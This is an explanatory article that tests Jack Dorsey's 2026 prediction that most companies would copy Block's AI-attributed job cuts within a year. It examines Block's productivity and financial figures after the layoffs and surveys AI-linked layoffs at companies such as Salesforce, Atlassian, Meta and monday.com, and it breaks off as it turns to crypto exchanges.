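# Jack Dorsey's prediction that most companies would copy Block's AI job cuts within a year

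## What Dorsey predicted and what would make it true

Block is an American payments company, founded in 2009 and based in San Francisco, that also operates in Canada, parts of Europe, Australia and Japan, according to Fortune (2026). Its two main businesses are Square, which sells shops and restaurants card readers and software for taking payments, and Cash App, a phone app that about 59 million people use each month to send, spend and borrow money. It also owns Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and then Block, runs the company.

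On 26 February 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and he gave AI as the reason. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published that day, he wrote that "intelligence tools", his name for AI software, had changed what it means to build and run a company. He believed that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes", and he thought most were already late. He also read this prediction aloud on that day's earnings call, in opening remarks that Block (2026) posted afterwards.

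Block was growing at the time. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells), which is the company's preferred measure of growth, rose 17 percent in 2025 to $10.36 billion. This growth matters to the forecast because layoffs at struggling companies are common and don't suggest that healthy ones will follow. Dorsey was claiming that a healthy company could do without about two-fifths of its people, and that most other companies would soon find the same.

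### The wording

"The same conclusion" refers to what Dorsey calls his core thesis, which has two parts. The first is that AI tools have changed how people build and run companies. The second is that a "significantly smaller team" using such tools can do more, and do it better. Many executives would accept the first part because it doesn't commit them to anything. Only the second has consequences for staff, and a company that has merely bought a lot of AI software has not reached that conclusion.

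Dorsey's thesis is also limited to a smaller team using "the tools we're building". Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told analysts on the call that the company had spent a couple of years on automation and tools of its own, and that each engineer was shipping over 40 percent more production code than in September. That is evidence about engineers at a software company that builds its own tools. Dorsey did not say in the letter whether the thesis also applies to, for example, an insurer that rents its AI from a supplier.

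"Similar structural changes" is even vaguer. Besides the cut, Dorsey promised to put AI at the core of how Block works, concentrate on four things and decide faster. In a post on X he wrote of "smaller and flatter teams", meaning fewer layers of managers. A company could copy much of this without laying anyone off. But when Angelo (2026) reported the forecast for Fortune the next day, in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, the headline described it as a prediction that most companies would make "similar cuts".

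The headline is narrower than Dorsey's words, but the context supports it. He opens the letter with the reduction in staff, and right after the forecast he says he would rather get there "honestly and on our own terms" than be forced into it. A company would not need to be forced to concentrate on four priorities. The natural sense of a *structural change* is therefore a lasting cut in staff and management layers, not a temporary saving or a hiring pause that ends when business picks up.

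Dorsey didn't say how large a cut would count as similar. He described Block's own reduction as "nearly half", although more than 4,000 people out of more than 10,000 is closer to 40 percent, the number he and his colleagues had settled on. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) relays his account, from an April podcast, of how they reached that number. They asked how few people Block would need to keep its service running, then to satisfy its regulators, and finally to keep its promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They left some slack in case they had made mistakes, and he conceded that they had.

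A company can reach the same conclusion as Dorsey without making nearly as large a cut. An airline or a hospital chain, for example, might ask the questions he asked, agree entirely with his thesis, and find that it can spare only one person in twenty.

The deadline is the most definite part of the prediction. For the prediction to come true, most companies must have reached the same conclusion as Block and acted on it by 26 February 2027, a year after the letter. Block itself did so in well under a year. Its leaders tried out new AI models over the holidays at the end of 2025 and, by Dorsey's account, then took about three weeks to go from exploring the idea to carrying it out.

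But Dorsey also wrote, in the message quoted in eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*, that he could have "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out" instead of making a single deep cut. If most other companies cut gradually, he will have been wrong about the date, but that would not refute his thesis about AI.

### A majority of which companies?

Dorsey did not specify a country or a kind of company, so whether his prediction comes true depends almost entirely on which companies are counted.

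If "most companies" means a majority of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States, then 251 would have to make such cuts. Block is in the index, so 250 others would have to follow within a year, or nearly five every week.

If "most companies" literally means most American employers, the forecast fails. The US had a little over six million firms with paid employees in the early 2020s, according to Census Bureau counts, so a majority would be more than three million. About three in five of all these employers have fewer than five people on the payroll. Even if every firm with five or more employees copied Block, that would be only about two-fifths of the total. The rest of the majority would have to come from very small businesses such as garages, dental practices and corner shops, which have no management layers to remove.

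Dorsey almost certainly did not mean to count small businesses among "most companies". In the paragraph of the letter after the forecast, he describes the small businesses that use Square as people who will "feel the economic effects of this same shift" and whom Block must help through it, which suggests that he expected other companies to make the change. He was also writing to the shareholders of a large listed company. Large companies are therefore the fairest group in which to look for a majority, and the S&P 500 is a convenient stand-in for them.

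This choice is generous to Dorsey, since only 251 companies, rather than three million, would have to make such cuts. It also makes the prediction easier to check. Companies listed in the United States must disclose restructurings that are material to their finances, and the press follows the big ones closely. If a company of that size had dismissed two-fifths of its staff, people would know, so the lack of such reports for most of the index is evidence that the cuts didn't happen there, in a way that it wouldn't be for three million small firms.

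### Three readings of the forecast

An *AI-attributed layoff* is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI was the cause. *AI washing* means blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. Anyone can check whether an employer has named AI, but it is much harder to check whether it would have cut the same jobs regardless. People already suspected AI washing when Dorsey wrote. Angelo cites a January 2026 report in which the consultancy Oxford Economics traced many supposedly AI-related layoffs to earlier over-hiring.

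Block's cut is by definition an AI-attributed layoff because the company cited AI, even if over-hiring was the real cause. Block had not cited AI in its earlier rounds of layoffs, according to DL News. Dorsey admitted on X that the company had over-hired during the pandemic, but said it had corrected this in mid-2024.

An *announced job cut* is a reduction that an employer says it plans but may carry out later, only in part, or not at all. Even at Block, some of the 4,000 people were only "entering into consultation" on the day of the letter.

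With these terms the forecast can be read in three ways.

| Reading | What must be true by 26 February 2027 | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Most companies have cut a large share of their staff, as Block did, and named AI as the reason | Announcements or filings showing such cuts at 251 or more companies in the S&P 500 | A count that ends well short of 251 |
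| Middle | Most large companies have announced some AI-attributed cut together with a reorganisation | The same kinds of record, with a cut of any size | No such announcement from half or more of large companies |
| Loose | Most company leaders have concluded that AI lets them run with fewer people, whether or not they have yet cut | Representative surveys in which over half of leaders say so | Surveys in which most leaders say that they need as many people as before, or more |

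The strict reading is the closest to what Dorsey wrote and to what he had just done. "A large share" is vague, but it doesn't cover the cuts of 5 percent or so that big companies make in ordinary years. If this reading came true, 251 large employers would cut two-fifths of their staff, which would probably put millions of people out of work and be hard to miss in national employment figures. Steady employment would therefore count heavily against the strict reading, but a sharp fall wouldn't confirm it, because the fall could have other causes.

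The middle reading is harder to score because published layoff tallies usually count jobs, while the forecast is about companies. One company cutting 30,000 jobs adds as much to a tally as three hundred companies cutting 100 each, but only the three hundred would be evidence that most companies were making cuts. A company can also meet the middle reading by blaming AI for cuts it would have made anyway, without having reached Dorsey's conclusion. Another may cut jobs because of AI and not say so. One commentator in Fortune's report on Block said that some companies had played down the AI link, and that Block had not.

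The loose reading keeps "reach the same conclusion" but drops the structural changes Dorsey also predicted. If surveys supported this reading, he would have judged the mood of executives correctly, but the forecast as written could still be false. The result would also depend heavily on the survey's wording, because an executive who expects AI to shrink the workforce someday has not concluded that it can do so now. The starting point was low. Angelo mentions a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research released shortly before Block's announcement. It found that AI had yet to make any major difference to their firms' operations.

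A company that meets the strict reading will nearly always meet the middle one too, since it can hardly dismiss two-fifths of its staff without reorganising. A company that meets the middle reading is less certain to meet the loose one, because it may be AI washing, or announcing AI as the reason for its changes without believing it.

### What Dorsey has said since

Block's February call opened with the usual warning that the company accepted no duty to update its forward-looking statements beyond what the law requires, so Block does not have to report whether the forecast came true. Dorsey has still kept talking about other companies, but his emphasis has changed.

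On 31 March he published an essay with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital and a member of Block's board, on having AI do the coordinating that managers do. PYMNTS's *Block CEO Envisions AI Unseating Middle Managers* quotes them as saying that most companies using AI were "giving everyone a copilot", an assistant that makes the existing structure work slightly better without changing it. The essay did not retract Dorsey's forecast, which still had eleven months to run, but it shows that he would not count adding copilots as a structural change. High rates of AI use at work therefore cannot confirm the forecast by his own standard.

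By August, Dorsey's prepared statements no longer included the forecast. It appears neither in Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) nor in the opening remarks that Block (2026) released for that quarter's call. The letter mostly describes what sets Block apart. In it, Dorsey writes that many companies have their own data "but lack those capabilities" that Block has built around AI, and that they will end up depending on a single AI laboratory. When a JPMorgan analyst asked on the call how the reorganisation was going, he replied that Block's tools had let it do things other companies "just haven't been able to do with their organizational structure", according to the transcript VectorShift published. He added that Buzz, Block's new platform on which staff and AI agents work together, was meant for those companies as well.

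Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, summarizes Dorsey's view that week as being that other businesses can replicate the strategy. This is Adams's paraphrase, but it fits what Dorsey said on the call. It is a much weaker claim than his February prediction because it sets no date and doesn't say that most companies will follow, so a handful of successful imitators would make it true. Together, the August statements amount to a claim that other companies could do what Block did but were held back by their structures. For the original forecast to come true, most companies would have had to overcome that obstacle in under seven months.

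In November, soon after Block raised its full-year profit outlook (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*), Dorsey began selling Block's in-house AI tools to other companies as Builderlab, a product that builds on Buzz. He told the launch audience in San Francisco that Block had made the tools because it needed them, and was opening them to others because the commercial opportunity was far larger than Block, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the *Observer*. Dorsey now has a product to sell to any company that agrees with him, so what he says about other companies' readiness to follow is partly a sales pitch.

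## Block's own results after the cuts

Companies considering copying Block will want to know whether its cuts worked. By Dorsey's thesis, the smaller team should be doing more than the larger one did, so Block's survival alone is not enough. His March essay with Roelof Botha explains how this was supposed to happen.

### Managers as messengers

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha say one leader can manage only three to eight people well, a limit known as the span of control, so an organisation of thousands needs layers. In the Roman army, eight soldiers who shared a tent had a leader, ten such groups answered to a centurion, and further layers led up to a legion of about 5,000. In their view, each layer exists mainly to move information. Managers report what their teams are doing and bring decisions back down, and every extra layer slows this process. Zappos, Valve and other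 companies have tried to do without hierarchy, but Dorsey and Botha argue that large organisations always return to it because nothing else could carry the information.

They think AI can now pass information between teams in place of managers. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, designs and plans already exist as written records. AI software reads these and maintains a "world model" of the company, a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is delaying them and where resources are going. An engineer who needs to know whether another team has finished its part can consult the model instead of asking a manager to ask another manager. A second model covers customers, using data on what they earn, spend and borrow. If it shows that a restaurant will soon have its usual seasonal cash shortage, the software puts together a loan and offers it before the owner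 looks for one.

There is no permanent middle management, and three roles are left for people. Individual contributors build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each own one problem, such as the loss of merchants in one part of the market, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw on several teams to solve it. Player-coaches help the people around them develop, but still write code or design products.

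Managers settle disputes, choose whom to hire and deal with bad work, but the essay assumes that they mostly pass on information. It gives some of these other jobs to the player-coaches and the people who own problems, so part of management remains under a new name. Dorsey and Botha also concede that Block is "in the early stages" and that parts of the design will probably break before they work. They wrote this a month after the February layoffs, so the world model was a plan for managing without the 4,000 people who were cut and can't be what had made them unnecessary.

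Dorsey and Botha write in the essay that AI is "just a cost optimization story" at a company with no deep understanding of anything difficult. Such a company, they say, cuts staff, has better margins for a few quarters and is eventually swallowed by something smarter. They don't think Block is such a company. But by their account, cost-cutting alone can improve margins for a few quarters, so better margins at Block in 2026 cannot show that the new design works.

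Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* that by October Ahuja, Block's finance chief, was predicting that more companies would list AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, alongside human staff on their organisation charts. She had heard of "a couple companies" already doing so. She said the agents need context, an understanding of their goals and development over time, and she expects workers to train and deploy them. That work sounds much like management, so Block may end up with far fewer managers while spreading almost as much management work across all its staff.

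### More code per engineer

Block's evidence that the smaller team does more mostly concerns its engineers. The earliest figure came in February, when Ahuja said each engineer was shipping over 40 percent more production code (the code that runs the live products) than in September. It is unclear whether Block was counting lines, changes or something else. The whole increase came before the layoffs, so it suggests that the tools were helping a company of over 10,000 people but does not show that a smaller company was doing more.

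In the first-quarter shareholder letter included in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey reported that production code changes per engineer were up "over 2.5x" by mid-April compared with January, a period that spans the layoffs. That is a large rise in a short time, but a change can be one line or a thousand, and engineers who work with AI may split the same work into more changes.

The average can also rise without anyone working faster. Suppose five engineers each make ten changes a week and another five each make two, for an average of six. If the second five leave, the average rises to ten, although the team's total falls from 60 changes a week to 50. Block has not said that it dismissed its least productive engineers, but a company that chooses whom to keep will usually try to keep the best.

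A rough calculation of total output, the measure that matters for Dorsey's claim, favours him. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, it kept about 60 percent of them. With each making 2.5 times as many changes, the total would be up by half. But the number of changes per engineer may have stopped rising after April. VectorShift's summary of the August earnings call puts the increase since the start of the year at 150 percent, the same 2.5 times that Block had reported for April.

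Block has also published figures on how much of its coding AI does. In early April, its in-house system Builderbot was making 15 percent of production code changes almost by itself, with people only approving the release. Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90 percent of proposed changes in the first half of that month. By June, according to Block, agentic AI "helped write and review nearly all" production code changes. The June statement can't be compared directly with the 15 percent figure, because it includes any change AI helped with, however slightly, and the earlier figure covers only changes Builderbot made almost unaided.

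By Block's figures, the rate of incidents following a code change was over 70 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40 percent lower than in the previous quarter. Block credits both AI and a broader effort on reliability. Most of that quarter had passed before the layoffs, but Block says the rate kept falling in the two months after them.

This rate is per change, but customers experience the total number of incidents. If the number of changes rose by half while the rate fell by 40 percent, total incidents would fall by about 10 percent. That would be a modest improvement, but still a good result for a company that had just lost so many people.

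There is much less evidence about staff outside engineering. According to the spring letter, every employee was using AI tools by early April, but this measures use, not output. Insurers and banks would most want to learn from Block things like whether two compliance officers with AI can now do the work of three, which code counts can't show.

### The accounts

Block's financial results have been strong. In February, alongside the layoffs, it forecast 2026 gross profit of $12.2 billion and adjusted operating income of $3.2 billion (Payment Expert, 2026). Adjusted operating income is the profit from running the business, excluding restructuring costs, legal provisions and a few other items. Block has since raised both forecasts.

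| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit (change on a year earlier) | $2.91 billion (+27%) | $3.17 billion (+25%) | $3.24 billion (+22%) | $9.32 billion (+24%) |
| Adjusted operating income (change on a year earlier) | $728 million (+56%) | $864 million (+57%) | $923 million (+92%) | $2.52 billion (+68%) |
| Restructuring, legal and similar charges left out of adjusted income | $852 million | $369 million | $435 million | About $1.66 billion, of which $495 million for the February plan |
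| Forecast of 2026 gross profit, as revised with the results | $12.33 billion | $12.51 billion | $12.63 billion | |
| Forecast of 2026 adjusted operating income, as revised with the results | $3.34 billion | $3.47 billion | About $3.5 billion (implied by the 2027 target) | |
| Expected yearly savings from the February plan | | | $800 million to $900 million | |

The first two columns come from Block's letters to shareholders. The third comes from accounts of the November results by Shaju and Srivastava, by 24/7 Wall St. in *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), and by 品傳媒 in *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report that takes its figures from the shareholder letter. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* gives the estimate of yearly savings and the cost of the February plan.

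If those savings of about $850 million a year are real, the layoffs will recover their $495 million cost in about seven months.

Block's adjusted figures look much better than its unadjusted ones. Without the adjustments, Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter and operating income of $447 million in the second, down from $484 million a year earlier. The February layoff plan accounts for less than a third of the charges that Block leaves out of its adjusted figures, and legal provisions make up much of the rest. In early November, Block disclosed a preliminary agreement to pay the US Justice Department $764 million over its controls against money laundering, according to Radar Digital's *Block expects to pay US$ 764 million in DOJ agreement* (2026). Excluding legal costs makes sense when judging the layoffs alone, but shareholders still bear those costs.

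### Layoffs or lending?

商傳媒 points out that Block's spending on product development fell 11 percent in the third quarter, to $636 million, while gross profit rose 22 percent, and concludes that AI is filling the gap left by the job cuts. Gross profit is a poor test of Dorsey's claim, however, because companies deduct most salaries after calculating it. Laying off an engineer therefore doesn't raise gross profit, which can rise only if the remaining staff win more business.

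Block's gross profit did not grow faster after the layoffs. Growth had risen from 9 percent at the start of 2025 to 24 percent in the last quarter of that year, when Block still had over 10,000 employees. It peaked at 27 percent in the quarter of the layoffs, which Dorsey announced two-thirds of the way through, and then slowed to 25 and 22 percent in the next two quarters. These are excellent rates, but Block had already reached them with its larger workforce.

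Lending was the main source of the growth. Cash App Borrow offers small short-term loans, and Block nearly tripled the amount it lent this way in the first quarter, partly by making more customers eligible. Gross profit in the category that includes lending and banking rose by $823 million in the first half of the year, about two-thirds of the company's total increase. In the third quarter, consumer lending rose another 40 percent, to $19 billion.

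Lending more takes capital and a willingness to bear losses, but not many more people. Block's losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables (money that customers owe it) rose 195 percent in the first quarter, 99 percent in the second and 66 percent in the third, when they reached $602 million. Block attributes the increases mainly to the larger volume of loans and describes loss rates as healthy. Block also deducts these losses after calculating gross profit, so gross profit, its preferred measure of growth, includes the income from a risky loan but not the loss when the borrower fails to repay.

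The layoffs help explain the rise in operating profit. Savings of $800 million to $900 million a year amount to $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $443 million, or 92 percent, higher than a year earlier, so the layoffs could account for about half of the increase if the savings were in full effect by then. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the increase "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending, which seems too strong. Without savings of that size, adjusted operating income would still have risen by nearly 50 percent. The percentage increase is also large partly because the third quarter of 2025 was weak, with adjusted operating income lower than in the quarter before.

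Block's operating expenses in the second quarter, excluding restructuring and legal charges, were $2.32 billion, 16 percent more than a year earlier. Block spent less on product developers, but it spent more on marketing and lost more on loans. According to its spring letter, Block also expanded its field sales team, in the United States and abroad, by hiring more people to visit shops and restaurants and sign them up. Block credits that team with part of Square's growth.

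### The overhiring explanation

A simpler explanation for why Block could lose so many people and carry on is that it had too many to begin with. Its workforce grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, according to a count that The Decoder relays. By late 2023 it was about 13,000. Dorsey told staff around then that the company had grown far faster than its business, and Block capped its headcount at 12,000.

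Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024. That July, Dorsey reorganised the company by function, putting engineers from Square and Cash App, for example, in a single group (Fortune, 2024). Block cut another 931 jobs in March 2025. At that year's investor day, Block (2025) named the reorganisation as a key driver of its progress on efficiency. On 7 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10 percent of the workforce could lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Nineteen days later, Block announced the job cuts that it attributed to AI.

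Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor, calls Dorsey's letter "narrative substitution", in which a company replaces an embarrassing story with a flattering one (Malik, 2026). He argues that Dorsey presented an operational blunder as an AI transformation.

Dorsey admitted on X that Block had over-hired, and blamed his own mistake of building separate company structures for Square and Cash App, which lasted until mid-2024. But he wrote that the over-hiring charge "misses all the complexity" Block had taken on through lending, banking and instalment payments, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. He also said that gross profit per person had stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 through 2024 and that Block was now aiming for more than $2 million, according to Briefly's *Jack Dorsey's mea culpa on Block layoffs*.

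At the 2019 level of $500,000 in gross profit per employee, Block would have needed over 20,000 people to earn its 2025 gross profit of $10.36 billion, but it had about half that number. By that standard, the surplus staff from the pandemic had already gone before February 2026, which supports Dorsey's case more than his critics allow. Lending again weakens this defence, because it raises gross profit without needing many more staff. A company with plenty of idle people could still look lean if it lent enough.

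Block could reach its target of $2 million per employee just by carrying out the layoffs and meeting the forecast it had already made in February. That forecast was $12.2 billion, which comes to slightly over $2 million each for just under 6,000 employees.

The plan reported on 7 February, to cut 10 percent of the workforce, gives a rough idea of how much AI washing there may have been. That is about 1,000 people, or a quarter of the eventual cut, and Block was probably going to dismiss many of them whatever it said about AI. The AI models that Block's leaders had tried over the holidays are a reasonable explanation for the other 3,000. Ahuja told Fortune (2026) that nobody at the top had set a percentage. She said leaders across the company drew up their own plans, on condition that Block kept its platforms reliable, met its legal duties and could still build what it had planned. Even so,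 three weeks is very little time to work out which of 10,000 jobs software can do.

One worker who lost her job fits neither explanation for the cuts. Fortune (2026) spoke to O'Brien, who had joined Block only weeks earlier to work on goose, its open-source AI agent software. She was not a pandemic-era hire, and she was building the kind of automation the smaller company was going to depend on.

Block's accounts can't show whether the company had surplus staff or AI replaced their work, because in either case Block would lose two-fifths of its staff, its products would keep working and its profit would rise. What happens next should differ, because a company can cut a surplus only once, whereas Block should keep needing fewer people if AI keeps improving.

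### The November cuts

On 4 November 2026, the day after it raised its profit forecast, Block told some Cash App and Square employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, names three departments: customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. The number of people affected is not public, and Block declined to comment. The company had said its February restructuring ended in the second quarter, so these cuts were a new round.

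In February Dorsey defended a single deep cut over repeated rounds, which he said are "destructive to morale", distract people from their work and make customers and investors lose confidence in the company's leaders. By that argument, Block's new round has done some of the damage the February cut was meant to avoid, though the damage may be small if the round is small. People leaving now get three months of health cover, while those dismissed in February got six. Other companies may notice that the deep cut did not prevent a second round within nine months.

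The November round is ambiguous evidence about AI. The message to staff referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and to moving people to more complex work, but did not mention AI by name. If better tools did take over those tasks, that would give Dorsey's thesis some support, because continuing improvement in AI would have this effect. It would also be the first sign of such improvement in support and risk work, about which Block has published little. But the round is not clearly an AI-attributed layoff, so a careful count of such layoffs would probably leave it out.

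Block's cuts included customer operations and risk operations, where cutting too deeply would be likely to lead to slow answers to customers or missed fraud. So far customers have not left in large numbers. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, a million more than in June, and Square's payment volume in the third quarter was about 14 percent higher than a year earlier. But shops don't replace their payment system after one bad support call, and weak controls can take years to become a legal problem. Block disclosed the cost of its settlement over money laundering in the same week that it cut jobs in risk operations.

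### One company with nothing to compare it to

Comparing Block's results before and after the layoffs can't isolate their effect, because too much else changed in the same months. Block also had AI tools and a boom in lending, and the economy helped too. US growth in the third quarter was the fastest in a year, as Shaju and Srivastava note. Since there is no second Block that kept its 10,000 people under the same conditions, the closest real comparison would be with a group of payment companies and online lenders that adopted similar tools at about the same time without large layoffs. If their profits and products had done as well as Block's, the smaller team would have added little beyond the savings on pay.

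Block's case shows that a large, regulated financial company can lose two-fifths of its staff without falling apart within months. Block also raised its forecasts three times after the cuts, which may encourage other chief executives who want to cut as deeply. It is much weaker evidence that they would get the same result. Block had been shedding surplus staff for two years, its people worked remotely and left written records of nearly everything, and it had spent a couple of years building its own tools. An insurer with flat sales that cut as deeply would also lack Block's 40 percent rise in lending to offset its mistakes.

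## Technology and crypto companies that announced similar cuts

Companies count towards the majority Dorsey predicted whether they reach his conclusion on their own or after reading his letter. The letter could have influenced only cuts that companies decided on after 26 February 2026. Several technology companies had already named AI as a reason for layoffs by then.

### Cuts that came too early to be copies

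In one of the best-known cases, Marc Benioff, who runs the sales and customer service software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in September 2025 that AI agents had let him shrink his support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000, because "I need less heads". That was about 44 percent of the department, a slightly larger share than Block later cut from its whole workforce. But it was only about 5 percent of Salesforce, and some of those people moved to other jobs there. If AI is much better at some kinds of work than at others, many companies that use it well may cut one department heavily but their total workforce only slightly.

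Amazon announced far larger cuts, with about 14,000 office jobs in late 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), which Duarte was still updating in October 2026. Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, cited advances in AI as one reason Amazon could operate with fewer people. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts after the first round that it was about culture and, for the moment, not really about AI. Amazon also wanted fewer layers of management, so it was already making the kind of structural change that Dorsey later predicted, though its leaders disagreed about AI's role. The 16,000 jobs in the second round were a little under 5 percent of Amazon's office staff and about 1 percent of its roughly 1.5 million employees, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery.

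Pinterest, the image-sharing service, told investors in late January that it would cut less than 15 percent of its staff and put more of its resources into AI roles and products. Angi, an online marketplace for home repairs, cut 350 jobs that month, citing "AI-driven efficiency improvements".

Duarte's list also includes ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which cut 1,700 jobs in January, or 3.8 percent of its staff, as it reported record orders from the AI boom. Duarte means to list only cuts for which a company directly named AI or automation as a driver, but the remark he quotes from ASML's finance chief, that the company was making the changes "at a moment of strength", is not about AI replacing workers.

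On 5 February Gemini, an American crypto exchange (a marketplace where people buy and sell digital currencies), announced job cuts of roughly 25 percent. In *Gemini 2.0*, its founders, Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss (2026), wrote that a smaller organisation with the right tools "isn't just more efficient, it's actually faster". They believed this held for every engineer who took up AI and for other kinds of work. Dorsey published almost exactly the same thesis three weeks later.

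WiseTech Global, an Australian company whose software helps freight firms move goods across borders, announced its cut in the same week as Block. It planned to cut about 2,000 jobs, almost 30 percent of its staff, over two years. Like Block, it said AI had changed how it writes software. Its cut is the closest in size to Block's of those described here, and the company must have planned it before Dorsey's letter appeared.

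Some technology companies, at least, had therefore begun making similar cuts before Block did. Some of the companies that cut jobs later in the year would probably have done so even if Dorsey had said nothing.

### Doing the work, or paying for AI

An employer that attributes a layoff to AI may mean that software now does some of the work, or that it is cutting salaries to pay for AI. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres has not necessarily found that a smaller team can do more, and it might make the same cut even if AI had saved its employees no time.

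Atlassian, the Sydney company that makes the Jira and Confluence programs teams use to plan and document their work, announced its cut on 11 March, 13 days after Block. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff in a memo that about 1,600 of them, or 10 percent, would lose their jobs (Atlassian, 2026). He said the cut would "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and help the company reach lasting profitability sooner. Atlassian's approach was not "AI replaces people", he wrote, but it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI had no effect on how many people some areas needed. He promised dedicated leadership teams for groups of products and did not mention removing layers of managers.

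Cannon-Brookes had earlier argued roughly the opposite of Dorsey's thesis. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports his view that creating technology is "not output-bound". If there is always more worth building, a company whose engineers work faster will build more rather than employ fewer engineers. He expected Atlassian to have more engineers in five years. He may still be right, since Atlassian could cut jobs now and hire more engineers later.

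Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January. Investors were selling software stocks because they feared AI agents would make the companies' products obsolete. Atlassian's sales were still healthy, with cloud revenue growing by over 25 percent, but Cannon-Brookes wrote that the standard for a great software company had risen. AI may well have led to Atlassian's 1,600 job cuts by frightening shareholders, without doing much of the work of the people who lost their jobs. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also cites an older cause, the slowdown in the software industry since the pandemic.

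Atlassian probably did not copy Block in those 13 days. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* reports that the company had already estimated the layoffs would cost $225 million to $236 million and expected to finish most of them by 30 June. Atlassian had also analysed whether its choices fell unfairly on particular groups of staff. Block needed only about three weeks to prepare its cuts, so Atlassian could conceivably have been as quick. More likely, its plans were well advanced when Dorsey's letter came out, and his example at most made them easier to announce.

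Meta explained its layoffs mainly in financial terms. In April it said it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10 percent of its staff, to become more efficient and make room for new investments, according to Chapman (2026) in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*. Bloomberg reported that Meta would also leave about 6,000 positions unfilled. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) likewise describes the layoffs as a way to offset Meta's investment in AI, and adds that Meta might move another 7,000 people to AI work. By July it had moved about that many into new AI-focused jobs, according to Сизов (2026) in *Monday.com і ще 20 ІТ компаній*, a Ukrainian article.

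Layoffs can pay for only a small part of what Meta spends on AI. If each of the 8,000 people cost the company $500,000 a year, a generous guess that includes shares and benefits, Meta would save $4 billion a year. In January it had forecast capital spending of at least $115 billion for 2026, mostly on data centres, so the savings would cover less than 4 percent of that. They would do more to soften the effect of AI spending on reported profit, because a company deducts salaries at once but spreads the cost of a data centre over several years.

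Oracle, the database company, cut more jobs than Meta, removing 25,254 roles between January and early August, according to IANS's *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of a report by TradingPlatforms. That is about 16 percent of the 162,000 people Oracle employed in mid-2025, although some of the cuts may have come before Dorsey's prediction. A Financial Times analysis relayed by Сизов found that Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had together cut almost 50,000 jobs by late July while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Part of Microsoft's reduction came from voluntary buyouts, which pay employees who choose to leave.

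Other technology companies cut smaller shares of their staff. IANS lists 4,000 job cuts at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and 1,000 at Autodesk, which makes design software. Cisco's cut was a little under 5 percent of its staff. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, names Snap, the owner of Snapchat, among the companies that had recently linked layoffs and restructuring to AI. In May, Freshworks, which makes customer-service software, cut about 500 jobs, or 11 percent of its staff.

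In July, monday.com, a Tel Aviv company that makes software for teams to track projects, announced the deepest cut by a software company after Dorsey's letter. It told the US securities regulator that it would lay off about 20 percent of its staff, slightly more than 600 people, to become leaner and more focused while still investing in its AI strategy. It expected the restructuring to cost $45 million to $55 million. Like Block, monday.com was growing, and it still forecast that revenue would rise by up to 20 percent for the year.

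According to Сизов, monday.com co-founder Eran Zinman told staff that the company had not made the cuts to lower costs or to replace people with AI, but was adapting to a plan for AI products it had announced about a year before. A count of AI-attributed layoffs could reasonably include monday.com, because the company tied the reorganisation to AI, or exclude it, because Zinman denied that AI was replacing staff. If Zinman meant what he said, monday.com had not reached Dorsey's conclusion but wanted people with different skills to build a different product.

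In August, Salesforce made another cut, of 133 jobs in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue, effective 5 October. International Business Times UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) pairs this news with Benioff's remark about needing fewer heads, which was then almost a year old. But the cut affected fewer than one in 500 Salesforce employees. Any company of that size loses more people to ordinary resignations in a few weeks, so the cut is almost no evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

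### Crypto exchanges in a falling market

AI was even harder to separate from other causes at the crypto exchanges. They earn much of their money from trading fees, and people trade less when prices fall. Bitcoin lost about half its value between its record in October 2025 and early February 2026, so an exchange would have had good reason to cut staff that spring even if it had never used AI.

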